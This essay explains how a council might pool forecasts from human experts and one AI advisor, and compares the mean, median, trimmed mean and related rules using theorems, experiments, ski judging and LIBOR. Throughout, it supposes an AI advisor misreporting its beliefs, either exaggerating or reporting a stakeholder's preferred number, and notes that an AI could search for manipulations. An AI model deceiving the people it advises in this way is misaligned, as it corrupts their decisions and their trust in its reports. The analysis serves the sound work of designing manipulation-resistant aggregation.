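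When the humans shade their reports to counter the AI, the AI cannot move the forecast outside the range from 0.35 to 0.40, whatever its target. That range is less than half as wide as the one it has when the humans report honestly. The drawback for the council is that the forecast is 0.40 even when the AI has no stake in it.

Chambers and colleagues also show that the equilibrium forecast is the same as the odds in a betting pool. If each of the nine experts had an equal sum to bet on "flood" or "no flood", and the winners shared the pot, 40% of the money would be on a flood in equilibrium. A council that averages nine strategic experts therefore gets the same forecast as a small betting market, and loses the information that honest reports would have given it.

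Averaging goes most wrong for rare events. Suppose eight engineers believe that the upstream dam has a 0.01 chance of failing this year, and the AI believes 0.10. The honest mean is 0.02. In equilibrium the AI reports 0.90, the engineers all report 0, and the forecast is 0.10. The engineers can't offset the AI's exaggeration because their honest reports were already close to 0. Chambers and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which all but one of the group agree and the lone dissenter still determines the result.

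With three or more outcomes, exaggeration can leave everybody worse off. Suppose the river may stay below the wall, overtop it slightly or swamp the town. One expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Honest averaging yields 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium, the pooled forecast is 1/3 for each outcome, even though both experts believe the middle outcome has a probability of 1/2. Both would prefer the honest average.

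### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Chambers and colleagues assume that everyone has the same interests and the same attitude to risk, so people disagree only about probabilities. This would exclude the construction firm's AI, but the formula applies more generally. Renault and Trannoy first published it in 2005 for any vote decided by averaging, assuming only that each voter has a favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. Why a voter favours 0.60 doesn't matter. For the same reason, the logarithmic utility matters little when there are just two outcomes. It makes the pooled probability equal to the share invested, but experts exaggerate because each wants the forecast to be near a particular number.

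Their version also covers unequal weights, where the phantom values are running totals of the experts' weights, taken from the highest target down. They also note, crediting earlier work by Bilodeau, that several experts can't all gain by coordinating once the reports have settled. For example, two AI advisors that both want a higher forecast are both already reporting 1, so they can't raise it further.

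The assumption that Chambers and colleagues call stubborn disagreement is harder to accept. Under it, people don't change their beliefs when they learn what the others think. If the AI did learn from the hydrologists, the gap between its belief and theirs would be smaller, and so would the exaggeration it gets by multiplying that gap by nine. Stubbornness is a fair description of two camps in a long-running dispute over climate or public health, but it fits less well with a panel whose members the council chose because each knows something different.

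The theory also assumes that the experts know one another's beliefs and the council doesn't. This is plausible for hydrologists who have argued for years, but less so for a newly added AI. Renault and Trannoy report that in very large groups the result is the same whether or not people know each other's preferences, but this group has only nine members.

For large groups, Renault and Trannoy put the greatest possible gap between the honest average and the strategic one at about 0.21, when the honest average is 0.5. Their formulas allow a slightly larger gap. For example, if half of a group wants a forecast of 0 and the other half wants 0.5, the honest average is 0.25. The second half all report 1 to pull the forecast up, which moves it to 0.5, a gap of 0.25. The flood panel's gap is only 0.05 because its members nearly agree.

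### Experiments with averaging

People don't exaggerate as much as the theory predicts, at least not at first. In the earliest test, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good, with the mean vote as the result. They assigned each participant's preferences, so they could compare every vote with the preferences behind it. Two later accounts of the findings differ, though partial exaggeration would fit both. Renault and Trannoy say that participants didn't misrepresent their preferences strongly and that the outcome fell between the honest and the strategic one. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, count the experiment as support for extreme voting when the best strategy is easy to see.

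De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, put 168 students into groups of 21. Each student was given a position on a line from 0 to 20 and voted for any number on it. The result was the average vote. Each student earned 20 points minus the distance between their position and the result. Everyone played 25 rounds and, starting with the sixth, saw the average after each one.

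In theory, everyone below 10 should vote 0 and everyone above 10 should vote 20. Across all rounds, about 44% of votes matched this prediction, 8–9% were honest, and most of the rest fell in between. Before the students had seen any results, 25–27% of votes were fully extreme, so much of the exaggeration came with practice. Students who had taken a course in game theory exaggerated more. Telling students how the other positions were distributed made no difference overall, which is somewhat reassuring because the theory assumes people know each other's beliefs.

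Students' positions on the line also mattered. Those near the ends voted strategically 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the middle. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that people in the middle lose little by not voting strategically, because the average lands near them anyway. Most members of the flood panel are in that situation, since their beliefs are near the likely result.

The experiment is better evidence about reports than about pooled forecasts. The positions were spread evenly around 10, so honest and strategic votes both average near 10. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected a distortion like the flood panel's move from 0.35 to 0.40.

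Exaggeration almost vanished outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to divide real donations between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. Each group of 17 had 100 euros to allocate. Half of the groups used the mean of their votes and half used the median. Of the 74 people who voted under the mean, five said their vote differed from what they really wanted. People may not admit this, but the votes were also no more spread out under the mean than under the median, where voters gain nothing by exaggerating.

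The five who admitted misreporting were mostly good at it. Puppe and Rollmann worked out each person's best vote from the result and number of voters that person expected. One student who wanted 60 euros for the workshop should have voted 78 and voted 80. Two others matched their best vote exactly, a fourth came close, and the fifth went in the wrong direction. But voters in the groups using the mean expected about nine participants on average, when there were about five. An expert who similarly overestimates the size of a panel will exaggerate too much.

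People had more to gain from exaggerating in the laboratory than in Karlsruhe. The laboratory students had 25 tries and earned money for every point by which the result came closer to their position. The Karlsruhe students voted once, on a donation from which they gained little. Human experts asked for a single forecast about a river are closer to the Karlsruhe students, unless some of them own land behind the wall. The most likely danger for the council is therefore an AI that exaggerates its forecast while most of the human experts report theirs honestly.

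### Whether suspicious humans should shade in return

Suppose the humans come to suspect that the AI's 0.85 is an exaggeration. They might each lower their own reports to compensate, but only the five who believe the probability is below 0.40 want a lower forecast. One believes 0.40 and is content, and the two who believe 0.45 and 0.50 welcome the AI's exaggeration and would rather add to it. If each human misreports to pull the forecast towards their own belief, the panel ends up in the equilibrium described above, where the forecast is still 0.40. The humans have then given up honest reporting without changing the forecast.

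The humans could instead agree to keep the pooled forecast at the honest mean of 0.35. If the AI reported 0.85, each human would have to lower their report by 0.056. An AI that anticipated this would report 1, and each human would then have to lower theirs by 0.075 instead. The AI can't report more than 1, so the humans would succeed in keeping the forecast at 0.35.

But this correction only works if the humans are right that the AI exaggerated. If it had honestly reported 0.40, their correction would lower the forecast to 0.283. That error of 0.067 is as large as the biggest upward error the AI could have caused by lying. To work out the honest mean, the humans also need to know that the AI's true belief is 0.40. If they know that, they can tell the council, which can use 0.40 in the average.

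It is better for the human forecasters to tell the council, even if they only suspect that the AI is misreporting. The council can see all nine reports, question the AI's supplier and decide whether to count the AI's number. If the humans secretly shade their own reports instead, the council has nine unreliable reports rather than one, and the humans' track records are ruined for later questions. On this panel, the council would lose almost nothing by leaving the AI out, since the eight humans alone average 0.344.

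If the AI had found a crack in the wall and honestly believed 0.85, humans who lowered their reports to cancel its report would do far more harm, because they would remove the panel's most useful information from the pooled forecast.

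## What the median prevents and what it does not

Under the mean, the belief-driven AI reports 0.85 to bring the flood forecast to its own belief of 0.40. Under the median, it has no reason to report anything but 0.40. Economists call a pooling rule strategyproof if no expert can bring the result closer to its target by reporting something other than that target. The median is strategyproof under certain conditions, which matter a good deal to a council that doesn't know its AI's goals.

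### Why exaggeration gains nothing

The main condition is that each expert has single-peaked preferences. This means the expert likes one forecast best (its target) and likes other forecasts less the further they lie from the target in either direction. The preferences needn't be symmetrical. For example, an engineer may mind a forecast that is 0.10 too low much more than one that is 0.10 too high.

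The belief-driven AI, the construction firm's AI and the landowner's AI all have single-peaked preferences, but an AI that dislikes indecision might not. Suppose it likes 0.95 best but would also welcome 0.05, because either forecast would end the argument, and it likes forecasts less the closer they are to 0.50. If it reports 0.95, the flood panel's median is 0.35. If it reports 0, the median is 0.30, which is further from 0.50, so the AI prefers that result. This AI therefore gains by misreporting, and the median's guarantee doesn't apply to it because its preferences aren't single-peaked.

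Suppose an AI has single-peaked preferences and a target *T*. The two middle human reports are 0.30 and 0.35, so the median stays between them whatever the AI reports.

- If *T* lies between 0.30 and 0.35, reporting *T* makes the median equal *T*, and the AI can't do better than that.
- If *T* is above 0.35, reporting *T* gives a median of 0.35. A higher report changes nothing, and a report below 0.35 moves the median down, away from *T*.
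- If *T* is below 0.30, reporting *T* gives a median of 0.30. A lower report changes nothing, and a report above 0.30 moves the median up, away from *T*.

The same argument works for any eight human reports, with their two middle values in place of 0.30 and 0.35. The AI therefore doesn't need to guess what the humans will submit, which it would have to do under the mean. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, point out that reporting the target is still an expert's best strategy even if the expert has mistaken ideas about everyone else.

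The guarantee fails for an even number of experts if the council averages the two middle reports. Suppose the human who reported 0.20 drops out, leaving seven humans and an AI with a target of 0.37. If the AI reports 0.37, the middle two reports are 0.35 and 0.37, and the median is 0.36. If it reports 0.39 instead, the median is 0.37, which is its target. With only two experts, the median is the mean, and the AI exaggerates as it would under averaging. The council can restore the guarantee by always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or always the upper.

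### Moulin's theorem

Other rules besides the plain median are strategyproof. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) identified all the strategyproof rules that ask each expert for one number and treat the experts alike. Each rule adds phantom values, the fixed numbers that appeared in the analysis of averaging, to the experts' reports and takes the median of the combined list.

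The most general version uses *n* + 1 phantom values for *n* experts, which allows some useless rules. For example, with nine experts and all ten phantom values at 0.30, the forecast is 0.30 whatever anyone reports. A council will normally want the forecast to match the experts' reports when all nine report the same number. This requires one phantom value at 0 and another at 1, which cancel out in the median, so the council has eight left to choose.

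The table lists four choices for the flood panel. The honest forecast is the pooled forecast when the AI reports 0.40, and each range shows the pooled forecasts the AI can produce by varying its report.

| Eight phantom values | Resulting forecast | Honest forecast | Reachable range | Reachable range, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0, four at 1 | The plain median | 0.350 | 0.300–0.350 | 0.200–0.800 |
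| All at 0 | The lowest report | 0.200 | 0–0.200 | 0–0.100 |
| All at 0.10 | 0.10, unless all nine reports are higher or all nine are lower | 0.200 | 0.100–0.200 | 0.100 only |
| 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9 | The uniform median | 0.400 | 0.350–0.400 | 0.444–0.556 |

The third rule is hard to manipulate because the experts' reports have little effect on its forecast. It would suit a council that trusts a historical flood rate of 0.10 and wants to depart from it only if the experts all think it is too low or all think it is too high.

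Jennings and colleagues show that the uniform median is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that if some experts report 1 and the rest report 0, the forecast is the share who reported 1. It also gives the same forecast that strategic experts reach when the council averages their reports. A council that expects everyone to exaggerate under the mean could switch to the uniform median and get the same forecast of 0.40, and none of the nine experts would have a reason to misreport.

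Neighbouring phantom values are 1/9 apart, so the AI cannot move the uniform median by more than 1/9. On the split panel, this is a large improvement over the plain median, which gives the AI a range of 0.60. But the uniform median is as weak on rare events as strategic averaging. When the eight engineers all report 0.01 for the dam, the AI can set the forecast anywhere from 0.01 to 0.111, whereas the plain median stays at 0.01.

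The mean, the trimmed mean and the logarithmic pool treat all experts alike, but none of them is a median with fixed values added. Moulin's theorem therefore implies that, under each of these rules, an expert on some panel can gain by misreporting its target.

### When the target is not the belief

Under a strategyproof rule, a belief-driven advisor does best by reporting its belief, as the council asked, but a stake-driven advisor does best by reporting its target and has no reason to reveal its belief.

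The landowner's AI believes the probability of a flood is 0.40 and wants a forecast of 0.10. If it reported its belief, the median would be 0.35. It reports 0.10 instead, as the theorem predicts, and this still distorts the forecast by lowering the median to 0.30. Any other report up to 0.30 would have the same effect.

| AI's target | Best report under the median | Resulting median | Best report under the mean | Resulting mean |
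|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (landowner) | 0.10, or anything up to 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.306 |
| 0.40 (its belief) | 0.40, or anything from 0.35 up | 0.350 | 0.85 | 0.400 |
| 0.60 (construction firm) | 0.60, or anything from 0.35 up | 0.350 | 1 | 0.417 |

An honest report of 0.40 would give 0.350 under either rule. The median therefore completely stops the belief-driven AI and the construction firm's AI from steering the forecast, but it lets the landowner's AI do slightly more damage than the mean would. The firm's AI has a belief and a target that are both above 0.35, so reporting the target instead of the belief doesn't change the median. The landowner's AI has a belief above the two middle human reports and a target below them, so reporting the target lowers the median.

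A shift of 0.05 may be enough to change the decision. Under a rule to build the barrier when the forecast is at least one in three, the council would build it if the whole panel reported honestly, but not if the landowner's AI misreported.

The literature on strategyproof rules can be misleading here because most of it is about voting. Elections are meant to find out only which outcome voters prefer, so "truthful" means truthful about what one wants. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, apply the idea to experts' probabilities. One of their motivating examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time and has faced controversies over members' conflicts of interest. Their stated aim is to make it optimal for every expert to report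 "its preferred output". A committee member with shares in a drug company could meet that standard by reporting the probability that suits the company.

The table also shows that a council can learn little about an AI's motives from the median. The belief-driven AI gets the same result from reporting 0.40 as from reporting 0.99, so the rule doesn't discourage it from reporting 0.99. If it reports 0.99, the council can't use that report to check its calibration later.

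### Forecasting how high the river will rise

The council may want probabilities for how far the river might rise above the wall, because a low barrier would hold back a small overflow but not a large one. Suppose two hydrologists and the AI each divide their probability among three outcomes.

| | River stays below the wall | Overflow up to half a metre | Larger overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
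| Hydrologist B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| AI | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.217 | 0.150 |
| Middlemost cumulative | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Proportional cumulative | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last two rows show rules that Laraki and Varloot recommend. Both use cumulative probabilities, which give the chance that the river stays at or below each level. These are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 at the top of the wall, and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 half a metre above it.

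The middlemost cumulative takes the plain median at each level, which gives 0.60 and 0.90. A small overflow therefore gets the difference, 0.30, and a larger one gets the remaining 0.10. The proportional cumulative takes the uniform median at each level, which for three experts is the median of their probabilities together with 1/3 and 2/3. This gives 0.60 and 0.70, so a small overflow gets 0.10 and a larger one 0.30. Each expert's cumulative probability never falls as the water rises, so the medians never fall either, and the pooled figures always form a proper distribution.

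Laraki and Varloot call such rules level-strategyproof. Whatever level the council chooses, no expert can misreport to bring the pooled probability of staying below it closer to the probability the expert believes. The experts don't need to know the level in advance. Honest reporting is also best for an expert who wants the whole pooled distribution to be close to their own, as long as they measure closeness by the distance between the cumulative curves.

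In the example, a belief-driven AI can't bring either rule's result closer to its belief by misreporting. If it claims to be certain of a large overflow, the middlemost cumulative doesn't change, while the proportional cumulative raises the probability of a large overflow from 0.30 to 0.333, overshooting the AI's belief. That increase would serve the construction firm's AI, so an AI whose target differs from its belief can still gain by misreporting. Under the mean, the same claim would raise the probability from 0.150 to 0.383.

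When the experts' cumulative curves don't cross, as here, the middlemost cumulative copies one expert's distribution and discards the others. If two experts are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another, the third has no effect. The proportional cumulative would give these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Laraki and Varloot prove that it is the only level-strategyproof rule that always averages the experts' forecasts when each expert is certain of an outcome.

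But the proportional cumulative can give zero probability to an outcome that every expert thinks possible. Suppose the three experts put the chance of the river staying below the wall at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, and the chance of a small overflow at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. The uniform median is 2/3 for the river staying below the wall and also 2/3 for it causing at most a small overflow, so the pooled probability of a small overflow is zero. Laraki and Varloot don't consider this a serious problem when a decision depends on a single threshold. It would be serious for a council choosing between a low barrier and a high one.

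### Outcomes with no natural order

Cumulative probabilities make sense only if the outcomes have an order. If the council asks which of three defects is most likely to make the wall fail, the defects have no natural order. The council could take the median for each defect separately, but the medians needn't add up to one. If three experts each split their probability equally between two defects, and each leaves out a different defect, all three medians are 0.5 and the total is 1.5.

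An expert can exploit the obvious repair, which is to divide each median by the total. In their 2021 paper on mean and median voting, Puppe and Rollmann give an example with five people dividing 100 units of money among three projects. The numbers could also be percentages for three defects.

| Voter | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
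| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

If everyone reports their ideal split, the medians are 10, 10 and 60. They add up to 80, so the rule multiplies each by 100/80, giving (12.5, 12.5, 75). Voter 1 wanted less for project 3 and more for the other two. If voter 1 reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the first two medians are still 10, but the third falls to 30. The total is now 50, so the rule doubles each median, giving (20, 20, 60), which is exactly what voter 1 wanted.

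Voter 1's higher figures for the first two projects don't change their medians. Those projects gain because voter 1 has halved the median for the third, which makes the rescaling factor larger. Without rescaling, lowering the third project's median wouldn't help the other two, because each median depends only on the reports for its own project.

Rescaling doesn't always reward misreporting. Puppe and Rollmann prove that if one person's ideal is the median for every project, nobody gains by misreporting while the others are honest. Freeman and colleagues also devised a family of strategyproof rules for unordered outcomes, which adjust the phantom values until the medians add up correctly. These rules are strategyproof for experts who judge a result by the total of its differences from their ideal. But Laraki and Varloot show that with four or more outcomes, any rule that respects unanimous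 certainty and is strategyproof both for these experts and for experts who think in thresholds must be a dictatorship, which always adopts one expert's report. The council therefore has to decide whether its outcomes have an order before it chooses a rule.

### Whether anyone would find the manipulation

Puppe and Rollmann tested the rescaled median with 120 people in Karlsruhe, who divided 100 units among three projects in groups of five. Half of the groups used the mean and half used the rescaled median. Each participant had an assigned ideal split and earned more the closer the result came to it. For each set of ideals, participants played five rounds knowing only their own ideal and three more knowing everyone's. In two of the four sets, including the one above, one voter could have profited from misreporting, but nobody in that position found how.

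Participants still often misreported their ideals. Only 19% of votes under the rescaled median matched the voter's ideal exactly, compared with 6% under the mean. Most of the misreporting didn't hurt the person doing it. About 60% of votes under the rescaled median gave the voter as good a result as any other vote could have, assuming everyone else was honest. When a vote can't change the median, people seem to feel free to submit almost anything, and some said afterwards that they had been trying to irritate the others. Voters who could affect the result were honest more often, at 30% compared with 16% for the rest.

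Participants still earned more under the rescaled median, averaging 39.3 points per round compared with 33.3 under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann warn that this difference depends partly on the ideals they assigned.

An AI would probably have found the manipulation, though this is an inference because the experiment tested only people. There are only 231 ways to divide 100 units among three projects in steps of five, and (35, 35, 30) is one of them. A short program could try them all almost instantly, and current AI systems write much harder programs.

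The AI would still need a good estimate of the other reports. Suppose voter 3 actually submits (15, 8, 77) and voter 4 submits (70, 15, 15), each a move of five units. An honest report from voter 1 then gives (16.7, 16.7, 66.7), but the manipulated report gives (25, 25, 50), which is further from what voter 1 wants. Sealing the reports therefore gives some protection on unordered questions, but less against an AI that can predict the other reports well.

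### What the median costs in accuracy

The median uses less of the information in the reports than the mean does. With many independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. Forecasters' errors aren't that regular, and a few extreme reports can easily make the mean's variance the higher one.

In practice, the mean and the median perform about equally well. Alur and colleagues pooled ten forecasts per question from their own system on a set of ForecastBench questions. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and the trimmed mean 0.1142, while a single forecast scored 0.1182. Nearly all the benefit came from pooling rather than from the choice of rule. But these were ten runs of one system, so they differed much less than the members of a mixed panel would.

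Evidence from human forecasters slightly favours the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses data from the ACE tournament, a forecasting competition sponsored by US intelligence, and pools the first thirty forecasts on each question. The median generally did better than the mean, which fits its lower sensitivity to outliers. Keeping only the forecasters with the best records often improved the mean, but the median was harder to improve this way, presumably because it already limits the effect of the worst forecasts.

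Equal weighting may reduce the council's accuracy more than using the median does. In the language-model pairs that Peng and colleagues studied, weights fitted to past questions gave a better Brier score than the plain average in 949 of 1,121 cases. Two forecasts are too few to test the median, however. A weighted median, which counts some reports more than once, remains strategyproof on any one question if the council sets the weights beforehand and the total count is odd.

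Benchmark averages can hide the cases where the median does worst. If the AI alone knew of a crack in the wall and honestly reported 0.85, the mean would rise from 0.350 to 0.400, but the median would stay at 0.350.

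## Trimmed means in theory, in the laboratory and in LIBOR

A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median. If the AI finds a crack in the wall and honestly reports 0.85, the pooled forecast rises from 0.350 to 0.364, and the AI could not raise it any further by lying. Researchers seem to disagree about whether trimming is a good compromise. According to one theorem, it is the best possible defence against dishonest experts, but another implies that people exaggerate just as much with it as without it.

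### A dishonest minority

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies a panel of *n* experts who each answer yes or no. At most *k* of them are adversaries, who know the right answer, can see the honest reports and can coordinate. The others report what their own evidence indicates. The designer of the pooling rule doesn't know how the honest experts' mistakes are related; these experts might err independently or all at once.

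Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected error minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the experts' evidence relates to the truth. Without the subtraction, the worst case would always be a panel of honest experts who know nothing, and every rule would look equally bad. The best rule has the smallest worst-case regret.

If the error is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome (absolute loss), the best rule is to drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest. Its worst-case regret is

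regret = *e*(1 − *γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)

where *γ* is the share of adversaries, *k*/*n*, and *e* is the average chance that an honest expert's evidence points the wrong way.

Suppose the nine flood experts answer yes or no, the honest ones are right 80% of the time, and the prior probability of a flood is 50%. With no adversaries, the regret is 0.20. One adversary raises it to 0.229, two to 0.280 and three to 0.400. Only the adversaries' share of the panel matters, so ten on a panel of ninety do as much harm as one on a panel of nine. In this example, once adversaries exceed three-eighths of the panel, the theorem no longer applies and the council does best to ignore all the experts. That limit depends on how informative the honest experts are.

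In the worst case with one adversary, the council always sees an eight-to-one split. When eight experts say yes, the lone no may come from the adversary, and the eight honest experts are right. It may also come from the only honest expert who is right, with the adversary joining the seven who are wrong. The council can't distinguish these cases, but the ideal forecaster can, because it doesn't see the adversary's report.

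Trimming too much can be worse than not trimming at all, so the council needs to know roughly how many adversaries there are. With one adversary on this panel, the worst-case regret is 0.289 for the plain mean, 0.229 if the council drops one report from each end, and 0.267 if it drops two. It rises to 0.360 for the median, which trims the most and here amounts to a majority vote.

Guo and Kong also ran a test with 100 image classifiers as the honest experts and added adversaries that always opposed the majority. Plain averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. A majority vote stayed close to the theoretically best rule, mainly because the individual classifiers were accurate. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, plain averaging did better than the theoretically best rule, which is designed for a different kind of attack.

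### Squared error and probability reports

The theorem is of limited use to a council that wants a probability, partly because it uses absolute loss, under which a forecaster does best by giving the likelier outcome a probability of 1. The Brier score uses squared error, under which the best rule is more cautious. On the yes-or-no flood panel with one adversary, that rule's forecasts run from 0.229 to 0.771, whereas the trimmed mean's run from 0 to 1. To set those limits, the council has to know how reliable the honest experts are and how likely a flood was beforehand. If it knows neither, no rule guarantees a better score than answering 0.5 every time.

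The restriction to yes-or-no reports matters more, because it prevents an adversary from sounding more certain than an honest expert. Suppose instead that the experts report probabilities, and seven of the nine know nothing about the wall and report 0.5. One engineer has inspected it and knows whether it will hold, so she reports 0 or 1. The AI reports the opposite. Whatever the truth is, the council sees one 0, one 1 and seven reports of 0.5, so it can do no better than forecast 0.5.

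Guo and Kong prove that one adversary is enough to do this to any pooling rule, however many honest experts there are. With more than two possible outcomes, the number of adversaries required is one less than the number of outcomes. But the result depends on a case where one honest expert knows the answer and the others know nothing. They also show that, under squared error, the smallest achievable regret is no more than the square of the largest change that *k* reports could make to the ideal forecast. If each hydrologist holds a modest piece of the evidence, one report shouldn't change the ideal forecast much, so one liar can't do much damage to a well-designed rule. The danger is greatest when one expert may know far more than the rest, which is also when the council has most to gain from listening to that expert.

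### A panel on which everyone has a target

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, assume instead that nobody is honest by default. Each participant has a target, prefers results closer to it, and may report any number from 0 to 1. The model has no true answer.

Trimming makes such a group harder to analyse. If all nine experts report 0.70, no single expert can change the trimmed mean, because the rule drops a single stray report. Everyone reporting 0.70 is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if everyone's target is 0.20, and the same is true of any other shared report. Louis and colleagues therefore look for strong equilibria, in which no group of participants can all gain by changing their reports together. A strong equilibrium always exists, and for any given set of targets, all strong equilibria lead to the same result.

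That result is again a median of the targets and some phantom values. If an odd number *n* of experts report and the rule drops *k* from each end, the phantom values are

(*j* − *k*)/(*n* − 2*k*), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *n* − 1

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. When *k* is zero, these are the values 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on that describe strategic averaging. When trimming leaves a single report, half of them are 0 and half are 1, which gives the plain median.

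Unless trimming leaves only the median, everyone whose target is below the result reports 0 and everyone with a target above it reports 1. Apart from ties, at most one participant reports anything else. Louis and colleagues illustrate this with five people whose targets are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85.

| Pooling rule | Phantom values | Result if honest | Strategic reports | Result if strategic |
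|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Mean without top and bottom report | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the rule drops one 0 and one 1 and averages the remaining 0, 0 and 1 to get 0.33. If the person with a target of 0.15 reported it honestly, the rule would average 0, 0.15 and 1, and the result would rise to 0.38, further from that target. Trimming removes only two reports, so when everyone reports an extreme value, the remaining reports are extreme too.

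When panelists report strategically, more trimming never moves the result closer to 0.5 or further from the median target. People often trim to get a more moderate result, but on such a panel trimming may make the result more extreme.

The formula gives the following forecasts for the flood panel if all nine experts are strategic and the humans' targets are their beliefs.

| Reports dropped from each end | AI's target 0.10 | AI's target 0.40 | AI's target 0.60 |
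|---|---|---|---|
| None (the mean) | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| One | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Two | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Three | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Four (the median) | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Trimming affects the forecast only if the council drops at least three reports from each end, leaving three or fewer.

### The experiment in Cyprus

Louis and colleagues tested the theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every student had a starting point and earned 100 points minus the distance between that starting point and the group's choice. A third of the students used the mean of the votes, a third used the mean without the highest and lowest votes, and a third used the median. They played up to 80 rounds, with new groups each time.

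The results were much closer to the strategic equilibrium than to the honest outcome. Across the groups that used the mean or the trimmed mean, the best-fitting blend of the two put 77% of the weight on the equilibrium. Most votes under both rules were at one end of the scale or the other.

Dropping the top and bottom votes hardly made people more honest. The average vote was 20.3 points from the voter's starting point under the mean, 19.5 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. The median figure includes a good deal of harmless misreporting by people whose votes couldn't affect the result. Those in the middle position, whose votes could affect it, voted within 2.8 points of their starting point on average. Some people exaggerated less under the trimmed mean than under the mean. The average distance fell from 17.0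 to 14.3 points for the person in the middle of each group and from 18.7 to 16.8 for the two with the most extreme starting points, but it didn't fall for the other two.

Students were well placed to vote strategically because they knew everyone's starting point, watched the votes change on screen for 20 to 25 seconds, and could revise their own until time ran out. An expert who submits a single sealed forecast has none of these advantages. The researchers also chose starting points where the three rules should give different results, so the experiment doesn't show how often the choice of rule would matter on an ordinary panel.

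The journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), still reports that people polarize under all but the heaviest trimming. It adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst.

### Which assumption fits one AI among humans

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different panels. Guo and Kong consider a dishonest minority and an honest majority that doesn't react to it, while Louis and colleagues consider a group in which everyone pulls towards a target.

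A panel of one AI and eight human experts is closer to Guo and Kong's. Most of the humans would probably report honestly, as the voters in Karlsruhe did. If they do, dropping the highest and lowest reports gives the AI less than half the influence it has under the mean, and the AI gains nothing by reporting more than 0.50.

However, the adversary in their theorem knows whether the flood will come and wants the forecast to be as wrong as possible. The construction firm's AI doesn't know, and only wants to raise the forecast, which makes it more accurate if the river overtops the wall. The worst-case regret is therefore too pessimistic for this panel. The proof that trimming is optimal also doesn't apply here, because the flood experts report probabilities.

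Louis and colleagues' assumption becomes the better one if the council fills several seats with AIs from firms that each have a stake, or if the humans start exaggerating to offset the AI. A council that uses a trimmed mean should therefore also try to keep its human experts honest.

Ski judging provides some evidence from real panels on which one member has an obvious bias. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks and judges mark each run out of 100. Before the 2018/19 season, the final score was the mean of five judges' marks. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest marks don't count. Each judge on a panel comes from a different country, so a skier has at most one compatriot among them.

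Without trimming, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. With trimming, the gap was two-thirds smaller, at 0.125 points, but the estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain the fall. The fall was clearer in the men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, though this was one of several subgroups the researchers checked.

Even if the fall is real, trimming may not have caused all of it. Krumer and colleagues calculate that adding a sixth judge could account for a reduction of at most 20%. An automatic alert for outlying marks was also introduced a season after the change. The official results now strike through the marks that don't count, so everyone can see when a judge's mark was far from the others. If embarrassment restrained the judges, a council could get a similar effect by publishing which reports it dropped, although this would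 work on an AI only if its supplier cared about being embarrassed.

### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, tested trimming under much stronger incentives to misreport. It was a benchmark for the interest rates large banks paid to borrow from one another, and it determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The banks that supplied the quotes held many of these contracts.

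The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes how LIBOR was set. Each day, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11:00 in London. The rate was a judgement and didn't have to match any actual loan. Until February 2011, the US dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight. Subscribers to financial data services could see the average and each bank's quote every day.

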